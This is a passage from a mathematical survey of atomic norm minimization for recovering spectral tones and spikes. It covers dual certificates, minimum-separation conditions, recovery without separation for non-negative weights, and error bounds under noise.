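Flipping one sign gives the signal a(0) − a(½) = (0, 2, 0), which also has atomic norm 2. But for any f, the tones at f and f + ½, with suitable phases, reproduce this signal with coefficient magnitudes that also sum to 2. One optimal T(u) is twice the identity matrix, which has full rank, and the modulus of P is 1 everywhere. The program still computes the norm correctly, but its solution contains no information about which frequencies produced the signal.

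### Reading off the tones in general

With more samples, the dual route finds the frequencies from the p that the solver returns. Multiplying 1 − |P(f)|² by a power of z = e^(i2πf) gives an ordinary polynomial in z of degree 2n − 2. Candès and Fernandez-Granda compute its roots as the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its coefficients and keep the roots with |z| = 1. Because 1 − |P(f)|² is never negative, each of these is at least a double root, so there are at most n − 1 distinct ones unless the function is zero everywhere. Once the frequencies are known, the weights come from solving the linear system x = c₁a(f₁) + … + c_K a(f_K) by least squares. A root that does not belong to a true tone gets a weight of zero.

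In their tests on noiseless signals, with frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1, the average position error was about 7 × 10⁻⁹ with 51 samples and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 201. They did not prove that the root-finding step is numerically stable.

An optimal dual solution may also fail to identify the frequencies. If all the weights are positive, the vector p = (1, 0, …, 0) from the click example is always optimal, but it can't single out any frequency. For x = (2, 0, 2), for example, it also attains the optimal value of 2. The usual solvers don't return this p, because interior-point methods approach the set of optimal solutions from inside the feasible region and end up in the interior of that set. Tang and colleagues proved that if any optimal p has a polynomial that reaches modulus 1 only at the true frequencies, these methods converge to such a p.

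The primal route decomposes T(u) by finding roots or solving an eigenvalue problem. The decomposition is unique if the rank of T(u) is below n. Yang, Xie and Stoica show that at full rank, any chosen frequency appears in some decomposition. Neither route requires the number of tones in advance, whereas traditional methods depend heavily on estimating it correctly, as Chi and Ferreira Da Costa point out.

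### Missing samples

The program that decomposes a fully known x can also fill in missing samples. When a receiver records only m of the n samples, Tang and colleagues treat the missing entries of x as additional unknowns, require the others to match the recording, and minimize the same objective. In the dual, the entries of p at the missing times must be zero, so the certificate has only m free coefficients.

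Their theorem assumes that

- the m sampling times are a uniformly random subset of the n possible times,
- the phases of the s tones are independent and uniformly random, and
- any two frequencies are at least about 4/n apart, counting 0 and 1 as the same point.

The program then recovers all n samples and the exact frequencies with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ C · max{ log²(n/δ), s log(s/δ) log(n/δ) }

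for some constant C that does not depend on the signal. For a fixed δ, the second term is of order s log s log n. General theorems about recovering low-rank matrices would ask for a number of samples of order sn, which is more than the n that exist. The random phases may not be essential. The proof works for any symmetric distribution of phases, and Tang and colleagues believe that the assumption is only technical.

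The required separation depends on the time span of the samples, not on their number. For 40 samples spread at random over 256 time steps, it is about 4/256, or 0.016. For 40 consecutive samples, it would be about 4/40, or 0.1.

The proof starts from the certificate that Candès and Fernandez-Granda built for complete data. Tang and colleagues keep only its coefficients at the observed times and rescale them, which gives a random polynomial whose average is the original one. They show that the random polynomial stays close to that average on a fine grid, then bound how fast it can change between grid points, so it stays below 1 there too.

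They also compared the semidefinite program with ℓ1 minimization on grids of 4n, 16n and 64n frequencies. The 1,920 test signals each had between 64 and 256 samples, and the algorithms used 5, 10 or 20 samples per tone. Most of the signals' frequencies fell between grid points.

| Method | Median error | Median running time |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 34 s |
| ℓ1 on 4n frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 12 s |
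| ℓ1 on 16n frequencies | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 s |
| ℓ1 on 64n frequencies | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 s |

The finest grid took twice as long as the exact program and was still far less accurate. But these signals contained no noise. In a noisy recording, a grid error of 10⁻⁵ may be too small to matter, and the coarser grids were faster.

In another experiment, with n = 128 and frequencies at least 1.5/n apart, the program succeeded for s almost up to m/2. A signal of s tones has s unknown frequencies and s unknown weights, so any method can be expected to fail sometimes when s exceeds m/2.

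### Cost and higher dimensions

The matrix inequality makes the program exact but slow to solve. Bhaskar and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into simple steps and repeats them. One of these steps replaces an (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one. This requires an eigenvalue computation of order n³, so doubling the length of the recording makes each iteration take about eight times as long. Beyond a few hundred samples, this step takes most of the running time, and for very large problems they recommend the LASSO on a fine grid. Tang and colleagues tried a method of this kind on their missing-sample problem and found it could not reach the precision needed to locate the frequencies accurately.

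Problems with two or more parameters are even harder. In an image made of plane waves, each atom has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 entries, and the matrix grows to match, so each iteration takes about 260,000 times as much computation as for a 64-sample recording.

The theory is also weaker in higher dimensions, because the Fejér–Riesz theorem and the bounded real lemma hold for only one variable. Yang, Xie and Stoica proved that the Vandermonde decomposition still holds in higher dimensions if the rank of the matrix is smaller than the number of samples along every axis. For the 64 × 64 image, this guarantees a unique decomposition for up to 63 waves. They also show that the bound is tight, because at higher ranks some matrices have infinitely many decompositions.

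One way around this is to solve a sequence of larger and larger semidefinite programs, called a hierarchy of relaxations. De Castro and colleagues split the unknown measure into a positive and a negative part and describe each by its moments, the integrals of products of powers of the parameters. The program of order k uses moments of degree up to 2k, and with d parameters its size grows like k^d. If the rank of each part's moment matrix stops growing as k increases, the solution is exact, and each rank is the number of atoms in that part. In one example, they recovered six spikes in a square with a relative accuracy of about 10⁻⁶ in under three seconds. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa report that for two-dimensional tones the first level of such a hierarchy is usually enough in practice.

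### Curves that are not tones

The exact program extends to some atoms that are not pure tones. *When atomic norm meets the G-filter* (2024) gives a semidefinite program for tones that have passed through a known bank of linear filters, and *Line Spectral Estimation Using a G-Filter* (2026) extends it to several output vectors at once.

The bounded real lemma also applies when every atom is a fixed matrix B times a tone vector, because ⟨a(θ), p⟩ is still a trigonometric polynomial in θ, with coefficients B*p. When samples are missing, for example, B deletes the corresponding rows. Any closed curve with finitely many harmonics also has this form, including the circle with added harmonics from the previous section. The hierarchy of de Castro and colleagues similarly covers atoms whose entries are polynomials in the parameters, on regions defined by polynomial inequalities.

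No comparable exact program of finite size is available for a general smooth curve. If the atoms are Gaussian bumps, for instance, ⟨a(θ), p⟩ is a sum of bumps in θ, and there is no general way to write 1 − |⟨a(θ), p⟩|² as a square with a fixed number of coefficients. For a closed curve, one could truncate the Fourier series of a(θ) after m harmonics and solve the resulting problem exactly, but the answer would be exact only for the truncated curve, and the matrix would grow with m. Liu, Wei and Xia (2024), in *Revisiting Atomic Norm Minimization*, avoid the semidefinite program with a formulation that covers more general atoms and an algorithm that finds atoms one at a time and refines them. Solvers that move atoms directly need only a(θ) and its slope, but to confirm that no better atom exists, they have to find the maximum of the correlation over all θ.

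## How far apart must atoms be to be recovered exactly?

The semidefinite program always computes the atomic norm, but it recovers the true atoms only if a dual certificate exists for them. For tones, whether one exists depends mainly on how far apart their frequencies are compared with the resolution of the measurements.

Suppose there are s spikes with weights c₁, …, c_s at positions t₁, …, t_s between 0 and 1, and an instrument passes on only their lowest Fourier coefficients:

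y_k = c₁e^(−i2πkt₁) + … + c_s e^(−i2πkt_s), for k = −f_c, …, f_c.

The integer f_c is the cutoff frequency. These n = 2f_c + 1 numbers can also be read as a recording of s tones, where k indexes the samples and the positions t_j are the unknown frequencies. The minimum separation is the smallest distance between two positions, counting 0 and 1 as the same point.

Candès and Fernandez-Granda proved that if the minimum separation is at least 2/f_c and f_c is at least 128, the true spikes have strictly smaller total variation than any other measure that fits the data. The weights can be any complex numbers. If they are known to be real, a separation of 1.87/f_c is enough.

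The condition on f_c requires at least 257 samples. With exactly 257, the separation 2/f_c is about 0.016, or four steps of the Fourier grid. At this separation, up to f_c/2 spikes fit around the circle, or about n/4, where n is the number of samples. No method can always recover more than n/2 spikes, so the theorem covers up to about half that limit.

Guarantees based on coherence are far weaker here. For 1,000 measurements and a grid of 20,000 positions, Candès and Fernandez-Granda calculate that a refined coherence condition covers at most three spikes, while their theorem covers 250. The coherence condition also requires a separation that grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

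In two dimensions, a separation of 2.38/f_c is provably enough to recover real weights exactly, where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. A similar result holds in any number of dimensions, with a constant that depends on the dimension.

### Building the certificate

Proving the theorem requires finding a certificate for every choice of phases. If v_j is the phase of c_j, the certificate is a trigonometric polynomial q(t) with frequencies up to f_c that equals v_j at each t_j and has modulus below 1 everywhere else.

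A natural first attempt is to place a narrow bump of height v_j at each t_j and add them up. Candès and Fernandez-Granda use the bump

K(t) = [ sin((f_c/2 + 1)πt) / ((f_c/2 + 1) sin πt) ]⁴.

For even f_c, this is the square of the Fejér kernel with frequencies up to f_c/2, a standard nonnegative trigonometric polynomial. Squaring doubles the highest frequency to f_c, the most that the data allow. K equals 1 at t = 0, and its tails shrink as the inverse fourth power of the distance from 0. A higher power of the kernel would make the tails shrink faster but widen the central peak.

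The sum of the bumps is not quite a certificate, because the tails of the other bumps slightly change its value and slope at each t_j. The slope is the more serious problem. If |q| equals 1 at t_j and is still rising there, it exceeds 1 just beyond that point. The proof therefore adds a multiple of the derivative K′, which is zero at the centre of the bump but has a slope there:

q(t) = Σ_j [ α_j K(t − t_j) + β_j K′(t − t_j) ].

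The coefficients must satisfy q(t_j) = v_j and q′(t_j) = 0 for every j, which gives 2s linear equations in 2s unknowns.

The separation condition makes these equations easy to solve. At any t_j, the other bumps' values add up to at most 0.0063, while the bump centred there has height 1. Their second derivatives add up to at most 1.05f_c², compared with about 3.3f_c² for the bump at t_j. The system is therefore close to diagonal, so its solution is close to the first attempt. Each α_j differs from v_j by less than 0.009, and each β_j is at most 0.033/f_c in modulus.

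The proof must also show that |q| stays below 1 between the spikes. Within 0.165/f_c of a spike, the second derivative of |q| is negative, so |q| decreases from its peak at the spike. From there to 0.756/f_c, explicit bounds on the bumps and their tails show that |q| is at most 0.9999. Farther out, up to the midpoint between neighbouring spikes, |q| is at most 0.758. The assumption that f_c is at least 128 simplifies the bound on the tails of distant bumps. This bound can't rely on the tails cancelling each other, because the phases are arbitrary.

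### How small can the constant be?

The constant 2 in 2/f_c comes from this bump and these estimates. Candès and Fernandez-Granda mention a longer, unpublished proof for a separation of 1.85/f_c. In *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015), Fernandez-Granda reduced the constant to 1.26 for f_c of at least 1,000.

An example shows that the constant can't be much smaller than 1. If f_c + 1 spikes of equal weight are equally spaced around the circle, neighbours are 1/(f_c + 1) apart and all the coefficients y_k except y₀ are zero. Rotating all the spikes together doesn't change these coefficients, so no method can determine the positions from the data.

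That example uses more spikes than any method can handle. Candès and Fernandez-Granda also searched for failures with only 2 to 50 spikes on a grid of 4,096 positions. They placed each new spike where it made the atoms most nearly linearly dependent, then chose the weights that made the atoms cancel most. The results suggest that ℓ1 minimization needs a separation of at least about 1/f_c to recover every such signal. In *A Tight Converse to the Spectral Resolution Limit via Convex Programming* (2018), Ferreira Da Costa and Dai prove that minimizing total variation can fail at separations close to 1/f_c. They also cite simulations supporting the conjecture that any separation above 1/f_c is enough when f_c is large. Recovery therefore seems to work between 1/f_c and 1.26/f_c, but neither proof settles whether it does.

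### Two close atoms of opposite sign

Two atoms are enough to show why these failures happen. If a(t) and a(t′) are close together, their difference x = a(t) − a(t′) is a short vector. The true decomposition has a total weight of 2 however short x is, but the n Fourier atoms can reproduce any x with a total weight of at most ‖x‖. So when ‖x‖ is below 2, minimizing total weight returns something other than the true pair, even without noise.

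For tones, we can calculate exactly when this happens. If the gap δ is at most 1/(2f_c), a classical inequality for trigonometric polynomials implies that the atomic norm of the difference is 2 sin(πf_cδ). For example, at a gap of 1/(4f_c), the norm is 1.41 instead of 2. It reaches 2 only at δ = 1/(2f_c), which is half a wavelength of the highest frequency. This is the same limit as in the earlier example, where the certificate had to fall from 1 to −1. Larger groups of atoms may have to be about twice as far apart.

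Xu, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *Separation-Free Super-Resolution from Compressed Measurements is Possible*, proved that a limit of this kind exists for every continuous dictionary in a finite-dimensional space. Choose S atoms that span the space, make them the columns of a matrix A, and let σ_min(A) be its smallest singular value. Let β be the largest value of σ_min(A)/√S over all such choices. If atomic norm minimization recovers a(θ₁) and a(θ₂) whatever their weights, then

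‖a(θ₁) − a(θ₂)‖ ≥ 2β.

The proof bounds the length of the certificate p in two ways. When the weights have opposite signs, p must have correlation 1 with one atom and −1 with the other, so its length is at least 2/‖a(θ₁) − a(θ₂)‖. Its correlation with each column of A is at most 1, so its length is also at most √S/σ_min(A). Both bounds can hold only if the atoms are at least 2σ_min(A)/√S apart. Since β is positive and a(θ) varies continuously, the method must fail for some pairs of nearby atoms.

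The bound is weak because it is so general. For tones, β = 1, which gives the condition ‖x‖ ≥ 2 given above. With f_c = 32, this excludes only gaps below about 0.07/f_c, whereas the true limit for a pair is 0.5/f_c.

### Non-negative weights

If all the weights are positive, the certificate never has to change sign, and no separation is necessary. For up to f_c spikes, one can write it down directly:

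q(t) = 1 − c · sin²(π(t − t₁)) · … · sin²(π(t − t_s)), with 0 < c ≤ 1.

Each factor sin²(π(t − t_j)) equals (1 − cos 2π(t − t_j))/2, so it contains only the frequencies 0 and ±1. A product of s factors has frequencies up to s, which the data cover if s ≤ f_c. The product is zero at the spikes and positive everywhere else, and it never exceeds 1. So q equals 1 exactly at the spikes and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere. The s atoms are also linearly independent, so the true measure is the unique minimizer, no matter how close together the spikes are. The certificate for the two atoms at 0° and 60° in the earlier example has the same form, with s = 2 and c = 2. (Values of c above 1 are allowed as long as q stays above −1.)

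Candès and Fernandez-Granda trace the result for finite signals to work from 2005 and credit De Castro and Gamboa with extending it to continuous positions. The limit of f_c spikes can't be raised, because the f_c + 1 equally spaced spikes in the example above have positive weights and can't be recovered.

If the weights are known to be non-negative, there is nothing to minimize, because every non-negative measure that fits the data has the same total weight, y₀. The data also determine the integral of the product of squared sines. This integral is zero for the true measure, so it is zero for every non-negative measure that fits, and none of them can have weight away from t₁, …, t_s. The true measure is therefore the only non-negative one that fits.

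This argument extends to two dimensions. For a spike at (x_j, y_j), the factor 2 − cos 2π(x − x_j) − cos 2π(y − y_j) is zero only at that point. Multiplying one such factor per spike gives a certificate for up to f_c spikes at any separation. However, there are now (2f_c + 1)² measurements, so the guarantee covers far fewer spikes per measurement.

For other curves, exact recovery depends on whether some linear combination of the coordinates of a(θ) is zero at the true parameters and positive everywhere else. On an interval, such a combination always exists if the coordinates form a Chebyshev system. D continuous functions form a Chebyshev system if no linear combination of them, except the one with all coefficients zero, has more than D − 1 zeros. Geometrically, this means that no hyperplane through the origin meets the curve at more than D − 1 points. The powers 1, θ, θ², … have this property,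 and so do the values of a Gaussian bump centred at θ, measured at D different places.

Suppose D = 2s + 1 and the s true parameters lie inside the interval. Choose a second point close to each of them, which gives 2s points. With 2s + 1 functions, some combination is zero at all of these points. By the Chebyshev property it has no other zeros, and it changes sign at each one. As each extra point moves towards its partner, the two sign changes merge into a point where the function touches zero without crossing it. The limit is a function g that is zero at the s true parameters and has the same sign everywhere else. The argument from the previous case applies, with g in place of the product of squared sines. So 2s + 1 measurements determine s non-negative weights and their positions, however close the positions are. If the constant function is also among the available combinations, 1 − cg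 is a certificate for small enough c, and minimizing total weight gives the same answer even when negative weights are allowed.

According to *Multi-kernel unmixing and super-resolution using the Modified Matrix Pencil method* (2018), Schiebinger and colleagues treat positive measures without a separation condition, while Bendory and colleagues require one for signed measures.

The Chebyshev property is a strong requirement. The circle (cos θ, sin θ) fails it, because every line through the origin meets the circle twice and the property allows at most D − 1 = 1 intersection. A curve that doubles back on itself can also fail. Atoms on a surface cannot have the property when D is at least 2. The determinant of any D distinct atoms would have to be nonzero, but two points on a surface can trade places without meeting. Swapping them reverses the determinant's sign, so the determinant must pass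 through zero on the way.

Many sparse autoencoders also use non-negative codes, but whether their atoms meet these conditions is a separate question.

### Measuring distance along other curves

When weights can have any sign, separation matters again, and the distance between two parameters may be a poor measure of it. For example, signals that decay at an unknown rate θ have atoms proportional to e^(−θt). Rates of 1 and 2 produce clearly different signals, while rates of 100 and 101 are almost impossible to tell apart, although both pairs differ by 1.

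Poon, Keriven and Peyré (2018), in *The Geometry of Off-the-Grid Compressed Sensing*, instead derive the distance from the atoms themselves. Their starting point is the kernel κ(θ, θ′) = ⟨a(θ), a(θ′)⟩, the inner product of two unit-length atoms. Its mixed second derivative at θ′ = θ tells us how quickly the atom changes with θ. For real atoms with one parameter, this derivative equals ‖a′(θ)‖², and the distance is

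d(θ, θ′) = ∫ ‖a′(u)‖ du, taken from θ′ to θ.

This distance is the length of the curve between the two atoms. It doesn't depend on how we label the points on the curve, so measuring decay in rates or in half-lives gives the same distance. The table shows the distance for four families, with θ larger than θ′.

| Atoms | Distance d | Inner product as a function of d |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bumps of width σ | (θ − θ′)/(√2 σ) | e^(−d²/2) |
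| Decaying signals e^(−θt), scaled to length one | ½ ln(θ/θ′) | 1/cosh d |
| Tones with a large cutoff f_c | about 3.6 f_c(θ − θ′) | about sin(√3 d)/(√3 d) |
| Plain circle | θ − θ′, up to half a turn | cos d |

For decaying signals, the separation between two atoms depends only on the ratio of their decay rates, so rates of 1 and 2 are as far apart as rates of 100 and 200.

The recovery proof follows the same plan as for tones, with κ and its derivative in place of K and K′. The kernel must curve downward near d = 0 and stay clearly below 1 in absolute value farther away. The true atoms must also be far enough apart that the combined influence of the others at each one is small in value, slope and curvature. The required separation depends on how fast the kernel decays. The kernels of Gaussian bumps and decaying signals shrink quickly. The kernel of the tones shrinks only like 1/d, but multiplying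 each sample by a suitable fixed weight changes it to the faster-decaying K. For the plain circle, the inner product reaches −1 at the opposite point, so no separation satisfies the conditions.

Some dictionaries need no separation. Elvira and colleagues studied kernels with a kink at θ = θ′, such as e^(−|θ − θ′|), the kernel of pulses that jump up at time θ and then decay exponentially. Orthogonal matching pursuit fails on two Gaussian bumps, but they proved that it recovers any number of distinct atoms from a dictionary with such a kernel when θ is a single number. The weights can have either sign, and the method takes exactly as many steps as there are atoms.

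Minimizing total weight also recovers these pulses exactly. Some combination q of kernels centred at the true parameters equals the required sign, 1 or −1, at each of them. Between neighbouring parameters, q satisfies q″ = q, so it curves away from zero and can't reach 1 or −1. Beyond the outermost parameters it decays. So q is a certificate at any separation. This doesn't contradict the result of Xu and colleagues, because the pulses span an infinite-dimensional space. In terms of the distance above, the curve of atoms has infinite length between any two points. Elvira and colleagues also show that the result no longer holds in general when each atom has two or more parameters.

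### Getting below the limit

The limit for tones comes from minimizing total weight, so without noise a different criterion could in principle find tones that are closer together.

In the atomic norm program, Yang and Xie replace the trace of the Toeplitz matrix T(u), which is the sum of its eigenvalues λ, with the sum of ln(λ + ε), for a small ε > 0. Raising an eigenvalue from 0 to 0.1 increases this penalty much more than raising it from 1 to 1.1, so the penalty favours matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues. The criterion behaves like the atomic norm as ε grows and approaches a count of the tones as ε shrinks.

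This penalty isn't convex, so the algorithm solves a series of convex problems instead. In each round, it replaces the logarithm with its tangent at the previous solution T_prev. The result is an atomic norm program in which the price of a tone depends on its frequency. One unit of weight at frequency f costs an amount proportional to

√(a(f)* (T_prev + εI)⁻¹ a(f)).

This penalty is low near frequencies that had weight in the previous round and high elsewhere. The first round applies the same penalty to every frequency and is ordinary atomic norm minimization. In each later round, ε is halved until it reaches a minimum.

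In one example, Yang and Xie used 30 of 64 samples from a signal with five tones, at frequencies 0.1, 0.108, 0.125, 0.2 and 0.5. The smallest gap is about 0.25/f_c. After the first round, the region of the three lowest frequencies was clear, but not their number or exact positions. The tone at 0.125 was identified in the second round, and the other two were separated in the third. The relative squared error fell from about 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻²¹ over four rounds.

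They also tested five recordings at once, all with the same frequencies but different weights. With up to 20 tones and a minimum separation of at least 0.3/n, or about 0.15/f_c, they saw no failures in 20 trials per setting. But the frequencies were random, so many were farther apart than the minimum. In a noisy test with an array of ten antennas and 200 recordings, the reweighted method always found four sources near the true directions, including two only 0.2/n apart. Ordinary atomic norm minimization couldn't separate those two and always added false sources.

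The method took about eight to thirteen times as long as a single atomic norm program in that test. Its guarantee is also much weaker. The algorithm converges to a local minimum, and no theorem establishes how far apart the atoms must be for this minimum to be the true signal.

Xu and colleagues keep the problem convex but don't search for tones directly. They arrange n = 2N − 1 samples in an N × N Hankel matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the sample x_(j+k−2). If the signal contains s tones, with s at most N, this matrix has rank s. They fill in any missing samples by minimizing the matrix's nuclear norm. Given the number of tones, the MUSIC algorithm then finds their frequencies from the completed matrix's singular vectors.

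Close frequencies are less of a problem here because the atoms of the nuclear norm are rank-one matrices, and the singular value decomposition always writes the Hankel matrix as a sum of s orthogonal ones, even when two tones are nearly parallel. The method also works for tones that decay over time.

The worst-case guarantee requires

s < w/(2m),

where m is the number of missing samples and w is the smallest number of times that any missing sample appears in the matrix. With 127 samples, N is 64. If only the middle sample is missing, it appears 64 times, and the theorem covers up to 31 tones at any separation. If the first sample is missing, it appears only once, and the theorem covers none. For random phases, Xu and colleagues prove that more tones are recoverable when N is large, even if two of them are arbitrarily close, but again with only the middle sample missing.

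Recovery has succeeded in experiments far outside these guarantees. Xu and colleagues took 65 of 127 samples from a signal with eight tones and moved one tone towards another, reducing the gap from 0.03 to 0.0001, which is less than a hundredth of 1/f_c. The relative error stayed below 10⁻⁸ throughout, and MUSIC found all eight frequencies to four decimal places. With 62 samples missing, w/(2m) is at most 0.52, so the worst-case theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of even one tone. However, the experiment used a single set of weights and varied only one frequency.

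In a broader test with random frequencies, atomic norm minimization failed in a noticeable share of trials even when nearly all 127 samples were available, because some frequencies were by chance close together. Hankel recovery had a much sharper boundary between success and failure. When every sample is present and free of noise, Hankel recovery has no missing samples to fill in, and MUSIC alone finds the frequencies.

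Both methods depend on the algebra of exponentials. Yang and Xie need a Toeplitz matrix that encodes the frequencies, and Xu and colleagues need a Hankel matrix whose rank equals the number of tones. Samples of Gaussian bumps or of a general curve a(θ) usually don't form either kind of matrix, so neither method carries over directly.

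## What does noise do to the recovered atoms?

The certificates so far are for exact data. A real recording is y = x + w, where x is a sum of N atoms and w is noise, and no method can then return the true atoms exactly. An estimate can still have a rebuilt signal x̂ close to x, parameters close to the true ones, or the right number of atoms, and it can succeed at some of these while failing at others. For example, suppose a single tone, sampled 65 times, is replaced by two tones with half its weight each, one a tenth of a Fourier grid step above it and the other the same distance below. The signal changes by only about 2% and both frequencies are nearly right, but the number of tones is wrong.

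### The rebuilt signal

The BLASSO returns zero when no atom's correlation with y exceeds the penalty λ, so a sensible λ is large enough that noise alone would usually produce no atoms. *Atomic norm denoising with applications to line spectral estimation* sets λ to at least the expected dual norm of the noise, which is the average of the noise's highest correlation with any atom. For n samples of Gaussian noise with variance σ², the correlation with any one tone is typically about σ√n in size, and the highest correlation over all frequencies is about σ√(n log n). For n = 64, the paper's bounds put the average of this highest correlation between 12σ and 28σ, and the paper uses the upper bound as λ.

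This choice leads to a short error bound. Let r = y − x̂ be the residual, so that x̂ − x = w − r. Then, taking real parts of all inner products,

‖x̂ − x‖² = ⟨x, r⟩ − ⟨x̂, r⟩ + ⟨x̂, w⟩ − ⟨x, w⟩.

The optimality conditions of the BLASSO imply that ⟨x, r⟩ ≤ λ‖x‖_A and ⟨x̂, r⟩ = λ‖x̂‖_A. If λ is at least the dual norm of w, then ⟨x̂, w⟩ ≤ λ‖x̂‖_A and −⟨x, w⟩ ≤ λ‖x‖_A. The terms with x̂ cancel, which leaves

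‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ 2λ‖x‖_A.

Nothing in this argument depends on the atoms being tones or on their separation. For tones, it leads to an average squared error per sample of order

σ√(log n / n) · (|c₁| + … + |c_N|),

compared with σ² for someone who simply keeps the noisy recording.

Well-separated tones allow a faster rate. Tang, Bhaskar and Recht (2013), in *Near Minimax Line Spectral Estimation*, proved that if the frequencies are more than 4/n apart, the error per sample is, with high probability, of order

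σ²N log n / n.

This separation is about 2/f_c, as in the noiseless theorem. The sizes of the weights no longer matter. Ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the number of samples halves the error bound at the slow rate and quarters it at the fast rate.

An analyst who already knew the frequencies could achieve an error of σ²N/n, so not knowing them increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. Tang and colleagues also show that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable. If the frequencies come from a grid with spacing 4/n, the tones are mutually perpendicular, so a known lower bound for finite dictionaries applies. For the worst signal, no method can have an expected error below a constant times σ²N log(n/4N)/n.

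Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the semidefinite program in experiments that the fast-rate theorem doesn't cover, using signals with 64 to 256 samples and tones as close as 1/(2n). The program rebuilt the signal more accurately than MUSIC and two other classical methods over a wide range of noise levels, even though the classical methods received the true number of tones and the program used only an estimate of the noise variance.

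### Positions and the super-resolution factor

Total variation is a poor way to quantify position errors. If the true measure is a spike of mass 1 and the estimate is the same spike shifted slightly, their difference has a total variation of 2, however small the shift. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) instead blurs both measures to a chosen resolution 1/f_hi before comparing them. The super-resolution factor, SRF = f_hi/f_c, is how many times finer this resolution is than the resolution of the data, 1/f_c.

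They minimize the total variation among all measures that fit the data to within the noise level δ. If the true spikes are at least 2/f_c apart, the error after blurring is at most a constant times

SRF² · δ.

Doubling the desired resolution thus quadruples the bound. The bound holds for any noise of size δ, including adversarial noise. Because the program doesn't use f_hi, the same solution satisfies the bound at every resolution.

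The square arises because, near a true spike at t_j, the certificate falls below 1 by at least a constant times f_c²(t − t_j)². Each unit of weight moved a distance d from the spike therefore adds a shortfall of at least order f_c²d², and the noise allows a total shortfall of only about 2δ. So the weight at least d away from every true spike is at most of order δ/(f_cd)², which is SRF² · δ when d = 1/f_hi.

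In one example with 81 Fourier coefficients and noise with about 0.3% of the signal's energy, the estimated positions were very accurate, but a few faint spurious spikes also appeared.

For Gaussian noise, Tang and colleagues bound the errors in the estimated frequencies. If a true tone's weight is well above σN√(log n / n), at least one estimated tone has a frequency within a constant times 1/n of the true one. For strong tones, this bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the noise level. The estimated tones more than 0.16/n from every true frequency have a total weight of at most order σN√(log n / n), and in practice such tones rarely appeared. But these results allow several estimated tones to cluster around each true one.

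### One atom near each true atom

Duval and Peyré (2013), in *Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution*, found a condition that rules out such clusters. A signal usually has many certificates, and theirs is the shortest one, p₀. Let η₀(θ) = ⟨a(θ), p₀⟩ be its correlation with each atom. The non-degenerate source condition requires that

1. |η₀(θ)| < 1 at every θ except the true parameters, and
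2. the second derivative of η₀ is not zero at any true parameter.

The shortest certificate, p₀, matters because the BLASSO residual divided by λ converges to it as λ shrinks when there is no noise. This scaled residual is the projection of y/λ onto the convex set of vectors with dual norm at most 1. Noise shifts y/λ by w/λ, and projecting onto a convex set never increases distances, so the scaled residual moves by at most ‖w‖/λ.

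If λ and ‖w‖/λ are both small, the BLASSO's correlation function and its second derivative are therefore close to those of η₀. By the first condition, the function can reach 1 or −1 only near a true parameter, and by the second, it is curved there, so it can reach them at only one point near each true parameter. The BLASSO thus returns at most one atom near each true atom, and it returns at least one because its solution converges to the true measure. If the true atoms and their derivatives a′(θ_k) are also linearly independent, the solution is unique, and when λ is proportional to the noise, the errors in positions and weights grow at most linearly with the noise.

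One can check the condition by solving a linear system. Find the shortest p whose correlation function has the correct sign and zero slope at every true parameter, which is 2N equations, and see whether the result meets both conditions. For the earlier pair at 0° and 60°, with a constant coordinate and two harmonics, this gives

η₀ = 1 − 0.26(cos u − cos 30°)²,

where u is again the angle from the midpoint. The condition holds, although η₀ is still 0.995 at the midpoint.

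A signal can be recoverable without noise and still fail the condition. Duval and Peyré give an example with f_c = 6 and three equally spaced spikes. At a separation of 0.6/f_c, the true measure still minimized the total variation, but the function from the linear system exceeded 1, so the condition failed. It held at 0.7/f_c. When the condition fails in this way, the BLASSO can't return three atoms that converge smoothly to the true ones as λ shrinks, even with perfect data.

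The penalty weight λ has to suit the noise level. In another example with three spikes, the solution contained spurious atoms when λ was too small and lost true ones when it was too large. The theorem guarantees that a suitable range of λ exists when the noise is small enough, but doesn't give a threshold for the noise.

### The price of closeness

Positive atoms need no separation when the data are exact. With noise, the answer depends on how many are close together. Denoyelle, Duval and Peyré (2015), in *Support Recovery for Sparse Deconvolution of Positive Measures*, studied N positive atoms in one cluster with minimum separation Δ. The BLASSO returns exactly N atoms if ‖w‖/λ is below some constant and both λ and ‖w‖ are below a constant times

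Δ^(2N−1).

The constants depend on the type of atom, the weights and the relative spacing within the cluster, but not on Δ. The result also requires a version of the non-degenerate source condition for the limit in which the atoms merge. Denoyelle and colleagues proved that Gaussian bumps meet it for every N, and found numerically that the low-pass measurements used here meet it for up to f_c atoms. Some filters that amplify high frequencies don't meet this condition.

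For two atoms, the tolerable noise is proportional to Δ³, so halving the separation Δ requires noise 8 times smaller. For three atoms, it is proportional to Δ⁵, so the noise must be 32 times smaller. Averaging repeated recordings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so offsetting the halved separation would take 64 times as many recordings for two atoms and 1,024 times as many for three.

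A small example shows where the cube comes from. Compare two pairs of atoms:

- weights 0.5 and 0.5 at −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and
- weights 0.8 and 0.2 at −Δ/4 and Δ.

If we expand a(θ) in powers of θ around zero, the signal depends on the total weight, the weighted mean of the positions, the weighted mean of their squares, and so on. The two pairs agree on the first three, so their signals first differ in the cubic term, by about (Δ³/32)a‴(0). If the noise can be larger than this, no method can reliably tell the pairs apart.

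Detecting that there are two atoms is easier than recovering their positions. A single atom of weight 1 at the centre differs from the first pair by about (Δ²/8)a″(0), which shrinks only by a factor of 4 when Δ is halved. *A Theory of Computational Resolution Limit for Line Spectral Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2020) defines separate resolution limits for finding the number of tones and for recovering their positions stably.

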